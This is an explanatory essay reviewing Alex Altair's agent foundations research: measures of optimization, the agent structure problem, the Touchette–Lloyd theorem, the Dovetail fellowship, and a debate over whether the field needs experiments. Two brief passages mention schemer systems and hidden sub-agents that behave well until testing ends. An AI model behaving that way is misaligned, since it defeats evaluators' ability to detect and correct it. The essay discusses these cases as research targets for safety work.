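A ranking of states does not show how much better one state is than another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares two agents to show why this matters. One reaches the best state half the time and the third-best otherwise, while the other reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. The ranking alone is not enough to determine which agent is the better optimizer.

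The two agents can be compared by their average bits of absolute optimization, but the result depends on the prior. If the four states are equally likely, the first agent averages about 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the prior probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, from best state to worst, the first agent's average drops to about 0.87 bits and the second's stays at 0.99. The second agent now scores higher, even though the states are no better or worse than before. The 2024 post also notes that anyone who maximizes average bits is maximizing a reward, which makes it doubtful that ranking the states was enough.

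Altair replies partly that he works with deterministic systems, which follow a single trajectory, so there is no gamble to evaluate. That is a fair defence if the aim is to measure what a system did. It is less helpful for judging which of two AIs is the more powerful optimizer, because their results will be uncertain, and people would surely want such a theory largely for comparisons like this.

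### Measures that use utility

Altair himself had tried a measure based on utilities in 2012, roughly the rate of change of expected utility divided by its current size. This measure depends on where zero is set, and utilities have no natural zero. Raising expected utility from 1 to 2 is a gain of 100%. Adding 100 to every utility changes no choices, but it makes the same improvement a gain of about 1%.

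In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott tried to modify Yudkowsky's measure to account for utilities. He measured every outcome's utility from that of the worst outcome, and asked what share of the default expected utility came from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change this score, but adding a terrible outcome to the list can, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. MacDermott thought that this flaw could make the score arbitrarily low. By his formula, though, the score moves up towards Yudkowsky's original measure, because the differences between the other utilities hardly matter when all of them are measured from a far worse outcome. MacDermott also considered a method from John Wentworth, which converts utilities into probabilities so that maximizing utility becomes minimizing a description length. Doubling every utility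 then doubles the number of bits, so the bits are just units of utility.

*Optimisation Measures* sets out six formal requirements, including that the score should rise with expected utility, that rescaling the utilities should not change it, and that a random mixture of two actions should score the average of the two. The post then proves that any measure satisfying all six is expected utility with a particular choice of zero and scale. Yudkowsky's measure does not always rise with expected utility. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. Getting 3 for certain scores about 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between 0 and 4 scores 0.79, even though the gamble is worth only 2 on average.

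Scott Garrabrant's proposal, in the same post, drops the rule about mixtures. It scores an action by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well, so an action that disturbs the world a great deal for a small gain gets a low score. The post measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. As written, the formula gives an infinite score to an action that makes a fair coin certain to land heads, while Yudkowsky's measure gives it 1 bit. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would also give 1 bit.

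Altair was not persuaded that the search should involve utilities. He commented under the sequel that utility and optimization are separate natural concepts, and that maximizing utility is a case of optimization with additional structure.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later took a different approach. It measures how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that the system is pursuing a given utility function. A mouse that heads for the cheese, whichever side the cheese is on, scores well because supposing that it wants the cheese predicts its choices. The measure can be used without knowing how unlikely the outcome was, but someone must first identify which parts of the system are decisions, and a probe rolling into a crater makes no decisions.

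## From optimization to agents, and how researchers responded

A system can behave as if it had a goal even if nothing inside it represents that goal. Altair's drafts on optimization don't cover this internal structure, since they measure how far a system's state moves up a ranking, regardless of what moved it. The agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent in many environments must be built like one inside.

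According to *Agent structure problem*, a page on the wiki of Altair's research group Dovetail, Scott Garrabrant raised the idea in a short post in 2019. It became popular after John Wentworth described his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. In early 2024 Altair led a team of six on the problem at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. They worked a few hours a week and did not prove a theorem. That April Altair set out the problem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. He says it does not yet contain even a conjecture, because most of the terms in the main claim are still undefined.

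### From behaviour to structure

Agent-like behaviour here is roughly what the drafts called optimization. Agent-like structure has three parts: a world-model that starts with little or no information and improves as observations come in, a planning module that finds possible actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that determines which result the system prefers.

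Altair wants a theorem because many arguments about dangerous AI depend on counting. People argue informally about whether many or few of the systems that would do well in training would be schemers, and someone eventually has to count them properly. He would find a disproof just as exciting as a proof, since either would make him less confused about agents.

The model is a dynamical system with two parts, an environment and a "policy", a neutral word for something that may or may not be an agent. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action. The environment receives the action, changes its state and outputs the next observation. Work on embedded agency rejects this video-game picture of an agent separate from its world, but Altair uses it because the embedded version looks much harder. The model therefore assumes a boundary between the agent and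 the world, which one of the 2023 drafts had tried to find.

Suppose someone runs every policy in every environment of a large class and discards the policies that perform poorly overall. Altair wants a formula that takes a surviving policy's length (the size of its shortest description, or the number of parameters in a neural network), running time and performance, and gives the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. A formula that always gave zero would be true but useless. He hopes the minimum rises towards that of an ideal agent as the policies run for longer, perform closer to the ideal and have to be shorter.

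A giant lookup table is a potential counterexample to this idea. For any policy that performs well, there is a table that lists every possible history of observations and the action the policy would take after each. The table behaves identically but has no world-model, planner or values. However, it is enormous: with only two possible observations per step, it needs over a trillion rows for the fortieth step alone. Altair therefore proposes capping the length of a policy, at no less than the length of a real agent, so that only policies that somehow compress the table fit. He hopes the compression will turn out to be agent-like, but nobody on the team proved this. He also suggests enlarging the class of environments until the table lacks rows for some of the histories that occur.

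Short policies can also succeed without being agents. If all the environments are mazes without loops, "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end without determining which maze it is in. This is a problem for an argument on Dovetail's wiki. According to that argument, an agent that reliably moves the state up the ordering must be using its observations to determine which environment it is in, and so must have some kind of model. Altair responds in the 2024 post by requiring a diverse class of environments, but much of what a theorem would have to establish is how diverse that class must be.

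A reader asked how the approach would deal with smaller agents hidden inside a policy. Altair replied that a hidden agent would go undetected if it didn't affect performance during the measured period, although it would show up given unlimited time. This matters for safety because a system that behaves well until testing is over is one of the cases people most want to catch. The formula would give only a minimum, so a low number would not show that a system is safe.

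### How much a controller must know

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is about a much simpler version of the problem. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published it in 2000. MIT News reported at the time that each bit of information about a system allows a corresponding reduction in uncertainty. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong explainer from December 2025, presents the theorem as a step towards solving the agent structure problem.

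The environment starts in a random state X, a policy takes an action A, and the environment ends in a state Y. Entropy here has its textbook meaning, an average over a probability distribution. A "blind" policy chooses its action without any information about X, while a "sighted" one has some. The amount it has is the mutual information I(X;A), the number of bits by which learning the action reduces one's uncertainty about the starting state. The theorem is:

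H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

B is the largest entropy reduction any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. If a policy reduces entropy by more than B, its mutual information with the environment must therefore be at least as large as the excess.

The explainer illustrates this with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The starting entropy is 5 bits. A player who sees all five bits can reduce the entropy to zero, but one who sees none can only reduce it to about 4.94 bits, by always guessing the same string (other than 00000).

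A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last is 1 reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, to about 2.83. The sequel, *Proof Explained*, shows that B is 1 bit in this game. A blind player achieves that reduction by always guessing 11111 when the string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, which makes the output certain to be 00000. The theorem then implies that the player who sees four bits has at least 1.17 bits of information. The player actually has 4, so the bound is correct but rather weak. Testing the same player only on strings that end in 1 raises the bound to 3 bits. The bound rises to 4 if the rules also change so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000, because a blind player then cannot reduce entropy and B is zero.

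The proof groups the cases by the action the policy takes. Within a group the action is always the same, so the policy does no better there than a blind policy that always takes that action, and the average reduction within groups is at most B. Sorting the starting states into groups accounts for the other I(X;A) bits. Merging the groups afterward can only add entropy, so the result is an inequality.

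B has to cover every starting distribution because the states within a group may be distributed quite differently from the whole. Under the harsher rules, suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability, and neither is 00000. A player who can see which string was picked removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. A blind player guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. If B were the blind player's result in this case, the theorem would imply that the sighted player can't reduce entropy, which is false.

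This definition of B also limits what the theorem can detect. If any available action sends every state to the same result, like a switch that resets the whole system, a blind policy can remove all the entropy. B is then as large as it can be, and the theorem can't distinguish even a very well-informed policy from a blind one.

Having information also doesn't guarantee skill. A player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each has the full 5 bits of mutual information but never reduces the entropy. According to the explainer, mutual information is probably necessary for a world-model but not sufficient. Its analogy is noise-cancelling headphones, which have a lot of information about incoming sound and use it to cancel that sound, but don't plan anything.

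The theorem also doesn't account for how good the final state is. A policy that always brings about the worst possible state reduces entropy as much as one that always brings about the best, though the two would get very different scores under Altair's drafts. *Proof Explained* lists several extensions worth trying, including versions for expected utility, for policies that must remember earlier states, and for policies that model how the environment changes.

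### Teaching through Dovetail

By the time these explainers appeared, Altair was mainly teaching through a research group. In September 2024 he advertised for someone to work with him in *Work with me on agent foundations*, and he later named the group Dovetail. A $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risks, funded it. Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) gives a frank account of the first round. He accepted three of 14 applicants, and a member of the AI Safety Camp team joined as a fourth fellow. The fellows earned $25 an hour and had worked about 1,000 hours in total by mid-February.

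The fellows produced four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair encourages explainers partly because most research is badly explained and partly for the same reason he writes them himself, though he concedes they may take time away from original results. One of the fellows' explainers, listed in *Our Writings*, covers the internal model principle, a result from control theory often summarized as the claim that a regulator must contain a model of its environment. Altair was due to speak on "What is a world model?" at *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*.

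Altair found that new people needed about three months to get up to speed, which was the planned length of the fellowship, so he extended it by four months. The introductory posts had been online for about two years by then, but they were evidently not enough to prepare someone for this research, although they were never meant to cover most of what the fellows worked on.

Dovetail's wiki dates from the same period. It uses linked pages because, as Altair explains there, the field is hard to present in a single sequence. The retrospective adds the more practical reason that applicants and grant makers need details on different parts of the agenda. Altair was not very happy with the wiki and thought it should be about twice as long and better explained.

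The wiki also has a different purpose from the 2022 and 2023 posts. It is meant to show people who already know about AI risk where Dovetail fits in, not to persuade anyone. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes the group's main bets. One is that mathematicians can turn many of the arguments for existential risk into theorems. Another is that general features of an AI's architecture, such as how strongly it optimizes and how close it is to an ideal agent, largely determine whether it is safe.

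A grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for a larger programme. Dovetail (2025) offered ten-week fellowships, which could be extended to a full year, at a rate of £36,000 a year. Fellows would work under Altair and Alfred Harwood, who had been on the 2024 team. The suggested projects included extending the Touchette–Lloyd theorem to several time steps and improving a theorem by Richens and colleagues. They had proved that a policy able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, later extended that work to environments the agent can only partly observe, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*.

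The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) posted a notice in April 2026 for another Dovetail round, open to applicants with strong mathematical ability even without experience in AI safety. Dovetail now recruits mathematicians and teaches them the field, a change from the LessWrong posts, which explained the mathematics to readers interested in the field.

### The argument over feedback

In 2023, a commenter on *My research agenda in agent foundations* asked Altair what his feedback loops were. The commenter felt that the field was important but worried that nobody would know whether it was making real progress, and wondered whether researchers could do better than waiting a few years to find out.

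Another commenter thought that pressure for quick feedback would push people towards easy problems. Einstein noticed something strange about light at 16 and took about ten years to turn it into a theory, guided in large part by his own taste. The first commenter accepted the danger but replied that people can train research taste deliberately and that time is too short not to try. They disagreed less than it seemed, since the first commenter was asking for some attention to feedback and thought that Altair in particular might already be doing what made sense.

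Someone else asked why Altair did not study current neural networks if he wanted to know what real AI agents would be like. He answered that he wanted to influence which systems people build, so he needed to know what kinds of agent are possible. He did not necessarily expect future AIs to work in a wholly new way. He admitted that this approach was "a really long feedback loop" and said he regularly checked that his ideas could still apply to machine learning in principle.

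A harsher critic in the same discussion argued that interest in optimization had peaked around 2019 and 2020 and then faded because little followed from it. In the critic's view, a language model is an optimizer in several ways, including in its training and in how it learns from a prompt, but knowing this is not very informative. The critic also thought that intelligent systems are too complex to sort into sharply defined types. Altair's 2024 post partly answers this last objection by treating agent structure as a matter of degree, but it gives no way to measure the degree.

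The agenda contained one test of progress. Altair wrote that by the end of his third year he should have something that could coherently make a paper, and that after six years he hoped for a substantial body of results, even negative ones. The third year ended with 2024, and a few weeks later he wrote in the retrospective, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." By his own standard the work was behind schedule, and he deserves some credit for making that easy to see.

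### Not really math, not really science

In the August 2025 essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair tried to explain why he runs no experiments. Scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, while mathematicians derive theorems that need not describe anything real. He thinks agent foundations studies a real phenomenon almost purely with mathematics. This is possible because what makes something an agent does not depend on what it is made of.

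He says experiments would not help him because powerful agents did not yet exist and the AI models of the time did not show the phenomenon he wanted to understand. He also thinks researchers already have the facts they need, because they know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out, and have spent their lives around agents. But they don't yet understand what follows from those facts. He takes computer science as his model, since people worked out much of the theory of computation before they had modern computers, and much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers.

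The highest-scoring reply, which was longer than the essay, came from a now-anonymous commenter who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety. They were glad that Altair had tried but found the essay deeply unsatisfying, as they had virtually every other LessWrong post that tries to explain the field. They blamed the subject rather than the writers.

The commenter mainly argued that people find out through experiments whether a piece of mathematics describes anything. Elegant theories that turned out to be useful are famous, while the far more numerous useless ones are forgotten, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how likely an elegant theory is to be useful. Computation may just be an unusually tidy subject. The commenter also pointed out that Altair can test his ideas on humans and existing AI models, which are both agents to some extent. If a theory of agents does not apply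 to either, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first powerful AI, which may well be just as messy.

The commenter aysja defended the essay by listing ideas that began in thought, including Galileo's relativity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja also argued that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate can be worth accepting if the successes are valuable enough. The critic answered that the theories on the list succeeded because people later tested and corrected them.

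Altair replied that the critic had read "experiments" too broadly. He did not mean all contact with reality, and he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world. Once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it, but he does not have one yet, so there is nothing to check. He also stressed that the work's whole purpose is to reduce the risk from AI. The critic believed him and did not want to deny him funding, but still could not see from the essay how the field would help.

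This reply is more convincing than the essay, but it makes a weaker claim, defending theory before experiments rather than theory without them. The formula that Altair wants from the agent structure problem could in principle be tested by training small networks in many environments and looking inside the ones that do well. As he says, that would first require a definition of agent structure. But experiments can also help people choose definitions, and the critic is right that Altair gives this too little weight in the essay. His point about existing models also gets weaker as AI agents improve.

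People who work in or near the field were mostly friendlier, though not all were convinced. Mateusz Bagiński, who had been on Altair's 2024 team, was doubtful until he read the examples from computing, which persuaded him that pen and paper might be enough. He still thought agents might be more like complex systems, which researchers often have to simulate and observe. Cole Wyeth cited a prediction that had come true, that language models would do reasonably well at an idealized prediction task without special training, but he called its connection to theory very loose. Richard Ngo, whose earlier scepticism the critic had quoted, wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically and now thought even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics.

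One reader, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, saying that both study extreme cases that nobody can test. Altair called this a misconception and said he wanted a general theory of agency, with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked to see some of these predictions. Altair replied, without giving any, that Showell did not seem familiar with the breadth of the field.

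Altair wrote that Turing developed his theory to build better computers. A reader called gjm thought that the practical work came later, and another reader recalled that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The correction removes his best example of someone deliberately starting with theory to reach a practical goal, but it doesn't weaken his claim that theory can come before machines.

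The essay also drew a reply, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, from a reader outside the field who wanted to join in. The reader says they are no expert in mathematics but really like Dovetail's mission, and they took the discussion as a sign that the field's nature is still unsettled.

### Later use of the introductory posts

There is little evidence that people still use the introductory posts, and most of it comes from Altair's own group, Dovetail. *Order-theoretic optimization* continues the drafts' idea of a state ordering. *Defining agents* suggests detecting optimization as a first step toward detecting agents, the sequence Altair had defended in 2023. Outside Dovetail, the posts' clearest influence is still on the 2022 and 2023 arguments about complexity and measures of optimization.

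The 2024 edition of the "Shallow review of technical AI safety", the field's annual survey on LessWrong, links to Altair's later post on the agent structure problem, and the 2025 edition links to his later essay. The Touchette–Lloyd explainer defines entropy from scratch, and its note on how entropy relates to optimization cites Yudkowsky's 2008 post. On LessWrong's entropy page, the explainer had 31 points and no comments, while Altair's first post on entropy had a far higher score and 78 comments.
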